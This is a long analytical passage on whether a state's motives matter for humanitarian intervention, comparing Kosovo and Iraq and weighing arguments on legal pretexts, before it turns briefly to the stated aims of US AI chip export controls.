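Critics concluded from the altitude of the bombing that NATO put the lives of its own pilots far above those of the people it claimed to be rescuing. That is a serious charge, but it differs from the charge that the rescue was a pretext. A government that wanted only to display NATO's strength would have bombed from a safe height, and so would one that wanted to help the Albanians but thought its voters would not tolerate casualties. The altitude is therefore evidence of how much NATO was willing to risk for the Albanians, but only weak evidence of whether it was trying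 to help them.

NATO's defenders add that nineteen governments had to agree on the campaign, and that several would probably have abandoned it if it had required a ground invasion. If so, NATO had to choose between a cautious war and no war. This is a reasonable defence of each government but a weaker defence of the alliance, since its members could have agreed to accept more risk.

The altitude matters more on the evidence view. Someone who knew in March that NATO would not risk its soldiers could have predicted that it could not stop the expulsions while they were happening and would have to rely on Milošević giving in. NATO's leaders seem to have expected him to give in within days.

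### Chomsky's charge of pretext

Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of American foreign policy, argued in *The New Military Humanism* (1999) that NATO's humanitarian justification was a pretext. He pointed out that the mass expulsions came after the bombing began, so the bombing could not have been a response to them. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said in the first days of the bombing that an increase in Serbian attacks on civilians was entirely predictable.

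This objection counts more against NATO's planning than its sincerity. Governments may act to prevent a crime as well as to stop one, and Pattison describes the bombing as essentially preventive. Milošević's record in Bosnia and the expulsions of 1998 gave NATO reason to expect more. But if NATO's commander could foresee that the attacks would get worse, NATO needed a plan to protect people from them in the meantime, and it didn't have one. Anyone who requires a reasonable prospect of success should give the lack of a plan a good deal of weight.

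Chomsky also compared Kosovo with Turkey, a NATO member whose army destroyed thousands of Kurdish villages in the 1990s, largely with American weapons. The United States could have helped the Kurds by selling Turkey fewer weapons, so Chomsky didn't have to explain, as critics of selectivity usually do, why a state should have sent an army somewhere else too. The comparison is good evidence that concern for civilians counted for little when it conflicted with an alliance. It is weaker evidence about cases like Kosovo, where protecting civilians also served the alliance.

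Chomsky argues that the real reason for the Kosovo war was to preserve NATO's credibility, and with it American power. He may be right, but Clinton publicly listed NATO's credibility among his reasons. A pretext hides a government's real motive, so critics have to show that the concern for civilians was false, not just that there were other motives.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

The Commission on Kosovo concluded in 2000 that the war was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The Commission thought it was legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and because, in words Tesón quotes, the war "had the effect of liberating the majority of the population" from long oppression. These reasons concern necessity and results. Neither requires NATO to have had a particular motive, so Chomsky could be right about NATO's motives without refuting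 the Commission.

Parliamentary inquiries in Britain and the Netherlands also found the war unlawful but legitimate, according to Cryer and Simester. The Security Council rejected a resolution from Russia, Belarus and India condemning the bombing. But in September 1999 the 132 states of the Group of 77, an association of developing countries, declared that a right of humanitarian intervention had no basis in international law. The lawyer Alfred Rubin asked by whose standards the war was legitimate. He wrote that if NATO could decide because its members supplied the soldiers and the money, that was the logic that had led to imperialism.

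Rubin asks who has the authority to judge that a war is justified. That question would be just as pressing if NATO's motives had been perfect, because sincere people can judge badly.

### How the reasons for invading Iraq changed

The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003. Baghdad fell within three weeks, and the occupying forces never found the weapons of mass destruction they had said were there. Cryer and Simester divide the British government's case for the war into three periods, by which argument dominated.

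The first began on 8 November 2002, when the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, giving Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Britain then tried to obtain a second resolution expressly authorising force. By the end of February 2003 it was clear that the Council would not pass one.

In the second period, Britain argued that it didn't need a new authorisation. The Council had authorised force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and had suspended that authorisation in 1991 on condition that Iraq disarmed. In advice published on 17 March, the government argued that the authorisation had revived because Iraq had not complied. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned because she disagreed. Cryer and Simester also find the argument unconvincing, partly because several Council members had voted for Resolution 1441 on the understanding that it did not permit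 force without a further decision.

In the third period, once the fighting was under way, ministers turned increasingly to the benefits for Iraqis. They had mentioned these earlier, but as a moral point and not a legal one. In Glasgow on 15 February, Blair set out the moral case for removing Saddam Hussein but said, "It is not the reason we act." The reason, he said, was the United Nations mandate on weapons of mass destruction, but the moral case meant that Britain could act with a clear conscience if it had to.

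Britain could have made a humanitarian legal argument for invading Iraq, as it had over Kosovo four years earlier. Cryer and Simester think this argument would have been no more strained than the one Britain actually made. Britain passed over an argument it already believed in, which suggests that helping Iraqis was not ministers' main concern. It doesn't prove that they had no wish to help, since the government's lawyers may have doubted that Iraq was in a state of emergency.

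Tesón denies that the humanitarian justification was an afterthought. He says that Bush and Blair spoke of liberating Iraq before, during and after the war, and that everyone in the public debate saw Hussein's tyranny as a reason to invade. His account is compatible with what Cryer and Simester report, because a reason can be present throughout and still be minor until the other reasons fail.

### Human Rights Watch's case against the label

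Roth's *War in Iraq* (January 2004) explained why Human Rights Watch did not regard the invasion as a humanitarian intervention. The organisation had taken no position on the war beforehand and still did not say whether other reasons might have justified it. Human Rights Watch's *New Global Survey Analyzes War and Human Rights* (2004), which announced the essay, acknowledged that the invasion had ended a brutal government's rule.

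Roth first argues that only genocide or comparable mass killing, under way or imminent, can justify an intervention without the government's consent. War kills a great many people, so only preventing killing on a large scale can justify it. States also have limited forces, and if they use them against lesser abuses they may have none left for the worst ones.

Hussein's government had crossed this threshold in the past. It killed some 100,000 Kurds in the Anfal campaign of 1988, and Roth thinks intervention would have been justified then. By March 2003 the killing had declined. Executions and torture continued, but nobody had evidence that a new massacre was about to start. Roth thinks past atrocities should be answered with prosecution rather than invasion.

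The threshold alone settles the matter for Roth, but he also considers five other factors:

- **Last resort.** Governments had never tried indicting Hussein, although indictments had helped to weaken Milošević and Charles Taylor of Liberia.
- **Purpose.** Concern for Iraqis was at best a subsidiary motive.
- **Conduct.** The invading forces took great care over fixed targets. But they launched 50 air strikes against Iraqi leaders without hitting one, and the American army fired cluster munitions into populated areas.
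- **Expected results.** It was probably reasonable in March 2003 to think that Iraqis would be better off without Hussein.
- **Approval.** No major international body endorsed the invasion. Roth would not insist on this in an emergency, but there was no emergency.

Only the fourth counts clearly in the war's favour.

Roth gives no weight to the common accusations that the United States ignored worse killing in Congo and that it had helped Hussein in the 1980s. At the Carnegie Council debate in 2005, he said he would have had no qualms about urging the United States to intervene if Hussein had been committing genocide in March 2003.

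### Did the coalition's motives cause its mistakes?

Roth includes purpose because he thinks it affected what happened to Iraqis. General Eric Shinseki, the American army's chief of staff, had said the occupation would need several hundred thousand troops. The Pentagon's civilian leaders sent about 150,000, too few of them trained in policing. Looting spread, and people emptied the arms depots. The American administrator, Paul Bremer, then disbanded the Iraqi army and police. Roth argues that a government mainly concerned with Iraqis' welfare would have prepared better.

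The comparison with Kosovo gives this some support. After the bombing, about 45,000 NATO troops entered Kosovo, which had roughly two million people. That was more than 20 soldiers for every thousand people, compared with six in Iraq, which had about 25 million people. But NATO entered Kosovo by agreement, after the Serbian army had left, and each of its members had to supply only part of the force.

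Roth's argument is weak because a government interested only in security should also have sent more troops. It needed them to guard the arms depots if it feared that Iraqi weapons would reach terrorists, and to keep order in the streets if it wanted a stable democracy as an example to the region. Roth himself suggests that the decision came from faith in high-tech weapons, a dislike of nation-building and wishful thinking. These explain the shortage of troops but are little evidence of whether the government was trying to protect Iraqis or Americans.

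His point about trials is more convincing. The Bush administration insisted that Iraqi courts try Hussein's officials, although Roth thought those courts were incapable of doing so fairly. It opposed an international tribunal, apparently because it feared lending credibility to the International Criminal Court. The administration thus put an American interest ahead of an Iraqi one. This counts against the coalition under the compatibility test too, though perhaps only against that decision and not the whole war.

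Pattison uses the same three kinds of evidence on Iraq as on Kosovo and reaches the opposite conclusion. The leaders mainly talked about weapons, they failed to prepare for disorder and used cluster bombs, and they had long supported sanctions that hurt Iraqi civilians. Some of this evidence is weak. NATO also used cluster bombs in Kosovo, where Roth reports that they caused about a quarter of the civilian deaths, so their use can't show that only one of the wars was humanitarian. Pattison also repeats a claim that the sanctions killed as many as 500,000 children, but demographers have since found that the Iraqi government manipulated the survey behind that figure. The leaders' statements before the war are the best evidence of the three, and they do differ between the two cases.

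### Tesón's defence of the war

Tesón argues that the critics mistake the coalition's motive for its intention. Whatever the coalition hoped to gain, he says, it set out to depose Hussein, did so, and then stayed to help Iraqis build a freer country. If it had wanted only to punish him, it could have left at once and saved many of its soldiers' lives.

Tesón finds two humanitarian reasons for the Iraq war. The narrow one is to free Iraqis from a tyrant, and the grand one is to defeat America's enemies by spreading liberal government through the Middle East, peacefully where possible. He admires the grand strategy but admits that it may fail, in which case historians would judge the war less kindly.

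Pattison replies that deposing a tyrant isn't humanitarian in itself. A state might do it for its own security, as Tesón would agree, so for the invasion to count as humanitarian, the coalition must also have intended to help the people Hussein ruled. In his best argument on this point, Roth asks us to imagine that a group of Iraqi generals had overthrown Hussein just before the invasion, promised to be just as repressive, and invited inspectors to search the country for weapons. Roth is sure that the United States would not have invaded.

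If he is right, neither of Tesón's reasons was enough to make the coalition go to war. The generals would have left Iraqis as badly off as before and would not have helped a plan for a democratic Middle East. But the example doesn't show that the coalition had no wish to free Iraqis. It might have been willing to fight only a regime that was both a threat and a tyranny, in which case removing either the threat or the tyranny would have prevented the war.

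Tesón also rejects Roth's threshold. If only continuing massacres justify intervention, he says, a murderous government can protect itself from intervention by finishing its killing quickly. Milošević sped up the expulsions once NATO began to bomb, and if he had completed them, Roth's standard would have ruled out a rescue. Tesón would permit intervention against severe tyranny, including pervasive and cruel oppression by a government whose worst crimes are in the past. In support, he cites the Commission on Kosovo, which mentioned the Albanians' long oppression as well as the continuing violence.

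Roth answered at the Carnegie Council that a government which speeds up its killing makes intervention easier to justify while the killing lasts. He is right, but armies take time to assemble, and the genocide in Rwanda was over in about a hundred days. Still, the difficulty of arriving in time is a reason to prepare earlier, not to fight a war when there is nobody left to save from the massacre. The Commission also helps Tesón less than he thinks. It praised a war that had both reversed a mass expulsion and ended oppression, so it didn't have to decide whether ending oppression alone would have been enough.

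Tesón also argued at the debate that if the invasion was unjustified, it was an act of aggression, and the insurgents were fighting a just war of defence. Roth avoided the argument by saying that Human Rights Watch never decides who is the aggressor. He could have replied that both sides in a war can be in the wrong. Tesón says the insurgents wanted to restore Hussein's rule or something like it, and if so, they lacked a just cause whether or not the invaders had one.

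One could reject Roth's conclusion without approving of how the coalition went to war. In *Humanitarian Grounds for Iraq War?*, Cole (2004), a historian of the Middle East, condemned the exaggerated intelligence and the disregard for the United Nations Charter, but did not agree that there were no humanitarian grounds for the war.

### Nardin's reply

Nardin (2005), in *Humanitarian Imperialism*, objects that Tesón departs from the traditional idea of humanitarian intervention, which is to rescue the victims of particular crimes. Tesón's standard of severe tyranny emphasizes what sort of government a country has, and treats its crimes as evidence of that. Someone applying it will therefore ask whether the regime deserves to survive rather than who needs rescuing now.

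Nardin thinks both of Tesón's reasons strain the traditional idea, though the grand one, making the United States safer by changing governments across a region, seems to strain it more. That is a foreign policy for a superpower, and Iraqis benefit from it, if they do, because of where they live. In *Of Tyrants and Empires* (2005), Tesón accepted the charge of imperialism. If it is imperialism for the dominant state to use its power to advance freedom and democracy, he wrote, "then I am a humanitarian imperialist".

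This reply is candid, but it doesn't answer the objection. Nardin could grant that a superpower should spread democracy and still deny that doing so by force counts as a rescue. The label matters because people accept humanitarian intervention only as a narrow exception to the rule against attacking other countries, and they make that exception because massacres are so terrible. A war to replace a bad government therefore needs a separate defence.

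### How many people died?

Roth and Tesón also give different figures for Hussein's crimes. Roth estimates that the Ba'ath government killed about 250,000 Iraqis, or more, in its last twenty-five years. Tesón says it killed about 300,000 Shia after the 1991 war alone, while Roth, at the Carnegie Council, put the deaths from crushing the 1991 uprisings at 30,000. The government was appalling by any of these figures, but the higher ones make the invasion look more proportionate.

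Roth compared the rates of killing before and after the invasion. A quarter of a million deaths in twenty-five years is an average of 10,000 a year. Iraq Body Count, a project that records civilian deaths from published reports, had counted about 25,000 in the first two and a half years of the war, which is also about 10,000 a year. The killing later got worse, and by the time American troops left at the end of 2011, the project had recorded more than 110,000 violent civilian deaths. In 2007 the United Nations refugee agency estimated that more than four million Iraqis were displaced, some of them since before the invasion.

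Hussein's government did most of its killing in a few years, so an average is misleading. Judging the war by its results depends on how many people he would have killed after 2003, which nobody knows. If he had carried on as in the last few years before the invasion, the war caused far more deaths than it prevented. If he had crushed another uprising as he did in 1991, the comparison would be closer.

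### Can a side effect justify a war?

Cryer and Simester argue that even if the invasion had left most Iraqis much better off, this couldn't justify it, because it wasn't why Britain invaded. Like Tadros, they think a reason can justify killing or using force only if whoever did it acted for that reason.

Cryer and Simester distinguish what we aim at from what we merely foresee by comparing two bombers in a just war. One bombs a suburb to terrorise the enemy into surrendering. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that this will kill people who live nearby. Those deaths are a side effect, and we ask whether the bombing does enough good to justify them. Cryer and Simester think good side effects can help to outweigh bad ones, but can't justify harm that somebody intends.

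Britain intended to invade Iraq, and it foresaw both that civilians would die and that a tyranny would end. On this view, the end of the tyranny can be weighed against the civilian deaths, but it can't justify the invasion itself. Only enforcing the Security Council's resolutions could do that, and Cryer and Simester think the legal argument for it fails. In Kosovo, NATO's stated reason for bombing was to avert the catastrophe. That is the kind of reason that could justify the bombing itself, though it doesn't show that the bombing was lawful.

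*Ends, Means, Side-Effects, and Beyond* (Enoch 2006) is a comment on their article and covers only morality. Enoch first objects that they confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is to blame. Like Kamm, he thinks bad reasons affect only blame, so Britain might deserve blame for a war it was permitted to fight.

Enoch's second objection applies even if the question is only about blame. He borrows Kamm's point that people can act because something will happen without acting in order to bring it about. In his example, he buys a car to get to work, and he would not have bought it at a higher price. He didn't buy it in order to pay a low price, but the price still helps show that his decision was sensible. Enoch calls a factor like this a condition of action.

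He reads Blair's Glasgow speech this way. Blair may have meant that Britain would not have gone to war only to help Iraqis, but also would not have gone to war over weapons unless it expected the war to help Iraqis. The benefit to Iraqis would then have been a condition of the war, and citing it afterwards would not be hypocritical.

Cryer and Simester anticipated this objection. They allow that the benefits may have played some part in the decision, but say it was the wrong kind of part. Enoch replies that they don't explain what the right kind would be. He also finds it odd that they let a side effect be weighed against civilian deaths. If it is hypocritical to defend an invasion by citing a benefit that didn't motivate it, he argues, it should be just as hypocritical to defend the deaths by citing that benefit.

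These are good replies, but it is hard to know whether Blair's statement fits them. That depends on whether Britain would have invaded an equally well-armed Iraq that treated its people decently. Perhaps it would not have, but that could be because a decent government would have seemed less dangerous. We would also expect the same words from someone who had already decided on war and wanted to reassure doubters.

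Finally, Enoch doubts that intentions matter much when the agent is a state. A state's intentions come from compromises among many people, and it is hard to see why they should matter morally in the way a person's good or bad will does. We might also excuse a private person for attending only to what they intend, but we expect governments to take responsibility for everything they can foresee. If so, all the expected effects of a war count equally, including the good ones nobody intended.

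None of this is enough to justify the invasion. Enoch assumes that its good effects outweighed the bad, but says he doesn't know whether they did. He also supposes that a humanitarian war would have been permissible. But if Roth is right that no massacre was under way or imminent in March 2003, the coalition had no humanitarian just cause, so it doesn't matter whether relief for Iraqis was its aim, a condition or a side effect.

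### The verdicts compared

Several of the verdicts would be the same if we exchanged the motives, although the two wars are often used to show that motives matter. Roth's threshold would still have ruled out the Iraq war if Bush and Blair had cared only about Iraqis, and the Commission's reasons for calling the Kosovo bombing legitimate would still have applied if NATO had cared only about its reputation. Where an author below did not judge one of the wars, the table applies that author's criteria to the facts.

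| Position | Kosovo | Iraq | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-purpose test | Passes if the purpose is what NATO set out to do; doubtful if protection alone had to be reason enough | Fails | Purpose or motive |
| Roth | Meets the threshold if mass killing was imminent; the lack of ground troops counts against its conduct | Not a humanitarian intervention | Just cause first, then necessity, purpose and conduct |
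| Tesón | Justified | Justified | Just cause, because severe tyranny is enough |
| Compatibility test | Motives pass; the means are doubtful | Fails for lack of an emergency, and some American interests conflicted with Iraqi ones | Just cause and means, with motive in a lesser role |
| Frowe | Permissible if only force could avert the expulsions and the bombing could be expected to help | Probably impermissible | Necessity, proportionality and expected results |
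| Pattison | Humanitarian in intention | Neither humanitarian nor legitimate | Intention for the label, mainly expected results for legitimacy |
| Cryer and Simester | The justification has the right form, but may not be sufficient in law | Humanitarian benefits cannot justify it | The reason for acting |
| Enoch | Permissible if the facts justified it | The same, and less blameworthy if the benefits were a condition of acting | Just cause and results; motive affects blame |

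## Does permitting intervention from mixed motives encourage pretexts?

Someone who approves of the Kosovo war could still oppose a law permitting similar wars, because any government could invoke the law, including those that would lie. Many international lawyers take this view of "unilateral" humanitarian intervention, meaning intervention by any number of states without the Security Council's authorisation. They fear that governments would use a legal right to rescue people as a pretext for wars they wanted for other reasons. Tolerating mixed motives seems to make this easier, because a government could admit that it stood to gain and still claim to care mainly about the victims.

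### Grotius and Vattel

The worry about pretexts is nearly as old as the legal doctrine of humanitarian intervention. Lawyers trace the doctrine to a 1625 treatise by the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who thought a ruler could make war on another ruler who was oppressing his own subjects. Goodman (2006), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, quotes his reply. Grotius admitted that people who want what belongs to others look for such pretexts, but said that a right "does not at once cease to exist" because evil men abuse it. He compared it to sailing the sea and carrying weapons, which pirates and brigands also do.

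This shows that abuse doesn't disprove a moral right, but it is a less convincing reason to make that right law. We let people sail because shipping is useful and navies can catch at least some pirates, whereas nobody in Grotius's Europe could arrest a king who abused the right to intervene.

In 1758, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that Grotius was wrong to give every sovereign a right to punish grave crimes that did that sovereign no harm. Vattel wrote that such a right "opens a door to all the ravages of enthusiasm and fanaticism" and gives ambitious rulers countless pretexts. Only the second objection is about pretexts. Fanatics may be sincere, so even a reliable test of sincerity would not have satisfied Vattel.

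Elsewhere in the same work, however, he allowed a foreign power to help people who had risen against an oppressive ruler and asked for its help. Outsiders can check whether people requested help more easily than they can check a king's motives, but an ambitious king can arrange for them to do so.

### Franck and Rodley after Bangladesh

Heller recalls in *The Myth of Humanitarian Intervention* that when India went to war in 1971, its government assured the Security Council that its motives and intentions were "the purest". Two years later the lawyers Thomas Franck and Nigel Rodley concluded that a legal precedent based on India's war would become "an unlimited fiat for larger states to oppress their smaller neighbors". They wrote that in most past cases where a state had claimed to be rescuing people, there was a strong suspicion that the facts, and usually the motive, were not as the state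 said. Franck later modified his position, but still thought the law was not ready for a humanitarian exception, because interveners would interpret it in their own favour.

One can accept all this and still be glad that India intervened. Oscar Schachter, another international lawyer, wanted to keep the ban but let states overlook a breach when the need was evident and the humanitarian intention clear. His proposal resembles the Kosovo Commission's later verdict of "illegal but legitimate". It allows few exceptions, but a government has to break the law to stop a genocide and trust that other states will forgive it.

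The British Foreign Office wrote in a 1980s paper that the scope for abusing a right of humanitarian intervention "argues strongly against its creation". By 1999 the government had changed its mind about the risk, and it relied on the right to justify bombing Serbia.

### What the objection has to show

Franck and Rodley's evidence concerns how often humanitarian claims have been false. The objection also depends on a permissive law causing wars that would not otherwise happen. Suppose that after a change in the law governments fight ten wars in the name of rescue, and that they are lying about nine. If all nine would have been fought anyway under a claim of self-defence, the change has produced one rescue and no extra aggression. But if two of them would not otherwise have been fought, it has produced one rescue and two wars of aggression.

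Governments have other justifications available. Schachter observed that they appeal to the accepted rules of the UN Charter in virtually every case. *Should International Law Recognize a Right of Humanitarian Intervention?* (O'Meara, 2017) lists the reasons governments gave for using force in Syria in 2014 and 2015. Six governments, including the United States, Britain and Turkey, cited their own or Iraq's self-defence, while Russia cited President Assad's consent.

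### Goodman's case for legalising intervention

Goodman goes further and argues that a legal right of humanitarian intervention might reduce the number of wars fought for ulterior motives. According to the summary in the American Journal of International Law (2006), which published the article, lifting the ban on such intervention would be "equally, if not more, likely" to reduce wars by aggressor states.

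The argument starts from the fact that aggressive governments want a justification and would often use a humanitarian one if the law allowed it. Defenders of the ban agree, since this is what they fear.

Next, Goodman uses statistical studies to argue that what a government says a dispute is about affects whether it leads to war. Most of these studies rely on the Correlates of War project, a database of conflicts since 1816. It records militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force short of war against another. Researchers classify each dispute by what the state seeking change had openly demanded beforehand, such as territory, a change in the other state's foreign policy, or a new government there. The database has no humanitarian category, so Goodman treats disputes about governments as the closest substitute.

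John Vasquez and Marie Henehan calculated how likely each kind of dispute was to escalate into war between 1816 and 1992:

| States in the dispute | Territory | Foreign policy | Government | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers | 42.0% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 24.6% |
| A major and a minor power | 47.8% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 20.6% |
| Two minor powers | 23.5% | 5.0% | 13.3% (not statistically significant) | 14.7% |

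Territorial disputes are the most dangerous in every row of the table. Goodman thinks war may become less likely if a government that wants a neighbour's province presents the dispute as one about how the neighbour treats its people.

The last step in the argument is that a false justification is likely to affect what the government does, because leaders can become trapped by their own propaganda. The political scientist Jack Snyder described such leaders in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, could tell his rhetoric from reality, but many of his supporters believed the rhetoric, and he sometimes felt obliged to act on it. In Germany before the First World War, middle-class professionals who had come to believe in the naval build-up were appalled when their government seemed weak during the Moroccan crisis.

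Goodman expects humanitarian justifications to bind leaders too. A government that says it is threatening war to stop abuses tells its voters and allies what would count as success. If the other side stops the abuses, the government will struggle to explain why it still needs to invade. The justification can also change who takes part in the decision. John Shattuck, then the State Department's senior human rights official, recalled that the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke brought him into the Bosnian peace effort because Holbrooke saw the conflict as a human rights war.

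### How strong is the evidence?

Goodman concedes that the researchers didn't design their studies to test the pretext objection and that his inferences from them are speculative. The statistics have two particular weaknesses.

A state may announce a claim to territory because it is already willing to fight for it. That willingness would then explain both the claim and the war, and a different public justification wouldn't make the government any less determined to fight.

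The comparison with territorial disputes may also be the wrong one. Humanitarian intervention usually involves a strong state and a weak one, and between such states, disputes about governments led to war slightly more often than disputes about foreign policy. So the figures would support Goodman's argument if a humanitarian justification replaced a territorial claim, but not if it replaced a complaint about foreign policy. Even Kosovo fits the categories badly. The researchers coded it mainly as a foreign policy dispute, perhaps because NATO talked so much about regional stability and its own credibility.

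The historical studies support the idea that leaders can become trapped by what they say, but it isn't clear whether this would make them more or less aggressive. Palmerston and the German government both came under pressure to be more aggressive. Voters who have heard for months that a neighbouring ruler is a butcher may not want a deal with him, even if he offers to stop.

The usual example of a humanitarian pretext is Hitler's, and it does not entirely support the objection. In September 1938 he justified his threats against Czechoslovakia by the supposed persecution of its German minority. The Munich agreement then gave him the regions where most of those Germans lived. That left him with no stated reason to invade, and there was no war that autumn. But a dictator who has no election to lose can drop one justification and find another, and Hitler occupied Prague the following March, though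 few Germans lived there. The pretext may have delayed him by half a year, but Czechoslovakia lost a large part of its territory in the process.

The evidence for Goodman's argument is stronger in democracies. In Kosovo, NATO settled for less than it had demanded before the bombing. It dropped its demand that its troops be free to move throughout Yugoslavia, and it accepted United Nations authority over the province, which gave Russia a veto. NATO governments had promised to get the refugees home, so they could make these concessions once Serbia agreed to withdraw.

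The few polls on the question found that only small minorities of Americans would support invading Iraq to save its people or promote democracy. If President Bush had been allowed only a humanitarian argument, he might not have been able to go to war. This suggests that humanitarian aims are a rather poor pretext for a government that has to persuade voters to risk their soldiers' lives, and that fear of attack is a much better one.

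All of this assumes governments still feel they need to justify themselves. In an early 2026 commentary, the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, says the United States openly wanted Greenland for its resources and strategic location, and offered no higher justification. Citing strategic location is still a sort of security argument. But if a government feels no need for a pretext, having to choose one won't restrain it, and a law that gives it another will make little difference.

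### Stromseth's reply

Jane Stromseth, a legal scholar, thinks a right to intervene, even with strict criteria, would give states that are "determined to use force" another theory to justify it. She opposes writing such a right into law any time soon, but she doesn't want to condemn every unauthorised rescue, and she supports the gradual acceptance of such interventions as cases arise.

Stromseth and Goodman disagree about how much a right of humanitarian intervention would add to the pretexts states already have. It would probably add little for a state that borders its target, since border incidents are easy to find or stage. It would be much more useful to a powerful state far from its target, which has a harder time claiming self-defence. Stromseth's worry seems most justified for these states, which are also the most able to ignore criticism afterwards.

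A permissive law could also give rebels a reason to provoke a massacre, if they know that one will bring foreign military intervention. Heller quotes Alan Kuperman's argument that Kosovo's Albanian guerrillas did this because they had no hope of winning alone. A foreign government with its own aims in the country might then encourage such rebels. This would be like the cases in which someone provokes an attack as an excuse for violence, except that the rebels do the provoking and their civilians suffer for it.

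### The recent legal case against the right

Heller (2021), in *The illegality of 'Genuine' unilateral humanitarian intervention*, argues that intervention without the Security Council's approval is illegal even when the motive is humanitarian, and that it amounts to the crime of aggression, for which the International Criminal Court can in some circumstances try a country's leaders. By Heller's count, only Britain and Denmark have specifically endorsed a right of unilateral humanitarian intervention, while more than 140 states have rejected it. These numbers are hard to rebut because customary international law depends on what states do and accept as law. Opinio Juris' *Why Unilateral Humanitarian Intervention Is Illegal and Potentially Criminal* (2017) adds that the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes well over half of UN members, condemned the Kosovo bombing. O'Meara asks whether the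 right *should* exist, and finds that human rights law, the laws of war and international criminal law all still leave the principle of non-intervention in place.

Heller also thinks few interventions would qualify under such a right. Andreas Krieg's study of nine interventions between 1991 and 2003 found that only three were primarily humanitarian: northern Iraq, Somalia and East Timor. The Security Council had authorised the last two. In northern Iraq, the coalition also wanted to keep Kurdish refugees from destabilising Turkey. Heller therefore thinks that legalising unilateral intervention would weaken one of the few clear prohibitions in international law for no discernible benefit.

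This argument depends on counting only primarily humanitarian wars as a benefit. Heller says the three most successful interventions were the wars in East Pakistan, Uganda and Cambodia, and that none was primarily humanitarian. Someone who judges interventions by their results could cite these wars as a reason to drop the requirement of good motives. They give less support to changing the law, because all three took place while the ban was in force.

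Supporters of a limited right think the present arrangement also damages the ban on the use of force. A writer for Just Security, an online law journal, argues that calling interventions illegal but legitimate is more likely to erode the ban than a narrow exception, because people get used to seeing states break the law with approval. Writing after the United States fired missiles at Syria in April 2017, Koh asks in *Humanitarian Intervention* whether we can live with such interventions happening regularly without a formal legal justification. He rejects what he calls the "never/never rule", that they are always illegal under both international and domestic law, and would allow a legal defence for those that meet strict standards.

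One of Koh's standards requires that the crisis threaten the acting states or their allies, for instance by driving out masses of refugees or spreading chemical weapons. This makes self-interest a condition of intervening, whereas the main-purpose test only permits it. The standard would exclude a state with nothing to gain, such as a distant country that wanted to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and admit only the kind of state that prompts the pretext objection. Koh may think that a threatened state has a stronger claim to act, but the requirement doesn't help distinguish sincere states from insincere ones.

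### Can multilateral approval expose a false claim?

If states can't be trusted to judge their own cases, somebody else could do it. The political scientist Stefano Recchia argues that governments should always get approval from the Security Council or, as a second best, from a regional organisation such as NATO or the African Union. He thinks the Council's procedures lead to better results, partly because they make it harder to use a rescue as a pretext, though he doesn't claim that the Council is democratic or fair.

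International bodies can send investigators to find out whether a massacre is happening. Other members can ask to see the intervener's intelligence and question how it was gathered. They can also demand evidence that the intervener has tried diplomacy and has the troops and the will to protect anyone. If a government refuses to answer, they have a reason to doubt its purpose.

Recchia recognises that exposure works only if going ahead without approval also harms a government's interests. He thinks it usually does. Voters and legislators in democracies want allies to share the burden, and the United States, for instance, found few countries willing to keep troops in Iraq after 2003. Even authoritarian governments want to reassure other states that they are not a threat.

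Russia's 2008 war with Georgia shows how both parts can work or fail. Russia said it was protecting the people of South Ossetia from genocide, and its officials spoke of about 2,000 civilian deaths. An inquiry commissioned by the European Union later put the number at 162 and found no evidence of genocide. But the inquiry reported more than a year after the war, when Russian troops were firmly established in South Ossetia, so it exposed the claim without doing much to penalize Russia for the war.

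Even when a state gets approval, that approval may show little about its motives. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* extends its doubts about collective action to the Security Council, where a unanimous vote may show only that the members' interests coincide. If all fifteen members have an interest in removing the same ruler, their unanimous vote is no better evidence of concern for his victims than a single member's vote would be.

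Recchia's partial answer is not to count approval from an improvised coalition, or from an organisation that its strongest member controls. For example, the Organization of American States approved the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, when the United States dominated the organisation, but condemned the American invasion of Panama in 1989. On this account, approval is informative if the body giving it could realistically have refused.

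The Security Council can refuse to authorize an intervention, but its members can also trade their votes. Recchia notes that before the 1991 Gulf War the United States offered Moscow hundreds of millions of dollars and agreed to lift sanctions on China. He suggests that Western governments could have sought a similar bargain with Russia over Syria. Such a bargain might have made a rescue possible. But a traded vote is not evidence that anyone examined the intervening government's stated purpose and believed it, so approval becomes less useful for exposing pretexts as it becomes easier to bargain for.

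### What approval can and cannot control

Outside institutions are much better at checking facts than motives. Investigators can count the dead, interview refugees and photograph burnt villages, and so stop a government from inventing a massacre. They can't tell whether a president who points to a real massacre is thinking about the victims or about the next election. Recchia accepts this because he wants the procedures to expose a false *purpose*, such as annexing a province, and doesn't object to an ulterior motive that supports the rescue.

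Approval also comes before most of the conduct that would reveal a motive. Russia abstained on the Council's resolution on Libya, then protested when the coalition set out to overthrow Qaddafi. But it could not withdraw the authorisation, because the United States, Britain and France each had a veto. Recchia accepts that the process tested the case for war poorly in Libya, because so many governments already favoured intervention. The process may therefore work worst when the members' interests coincide, as Jeangène Vilmer would predict.

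Authorisation can still limit what an intervener with doubtful motives can do. In June 1994, late in the Rwandan genocide, France asked the Council to approve a French-led force. According to Heller, scholars generally agree that France acted mainly out of national interest, particularly a wish to keep Rwanda out of the English-speaking powers' sphere of influence. Five members abstained, and the resolution gave the force only two months. The French left on time in August, so the Council had ruled out a long occupation without having to settle what France's motives were. But the resolution had not told the troops to arrest anyone, and many of the people who had organised the genocide escaped to Zaire through the zone the French controlled.

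## What do governments say AI controls are for, and what do the rules show?

A government doesn't need any outside body's approval to restrict chip sales, so no such body can question its purpose beforehand the way Security Council members can question an intervening state's. Anyone judging that purpose has to rely on officials' statements and the rules themselves. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, publishes its reasons with each rule, and senior officials have publicly defended the policy since 2022.

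### Three aims

Officials have given three reasons for AI controls: to keep advanced chips away from foreign militaries and spies, to keep the United States ahead in AI and, less often, to reduce the danger from AI itself. That danger includes the risk that developers can't control their systems, and the risk that a system would help almost anyone make a biological weapon.

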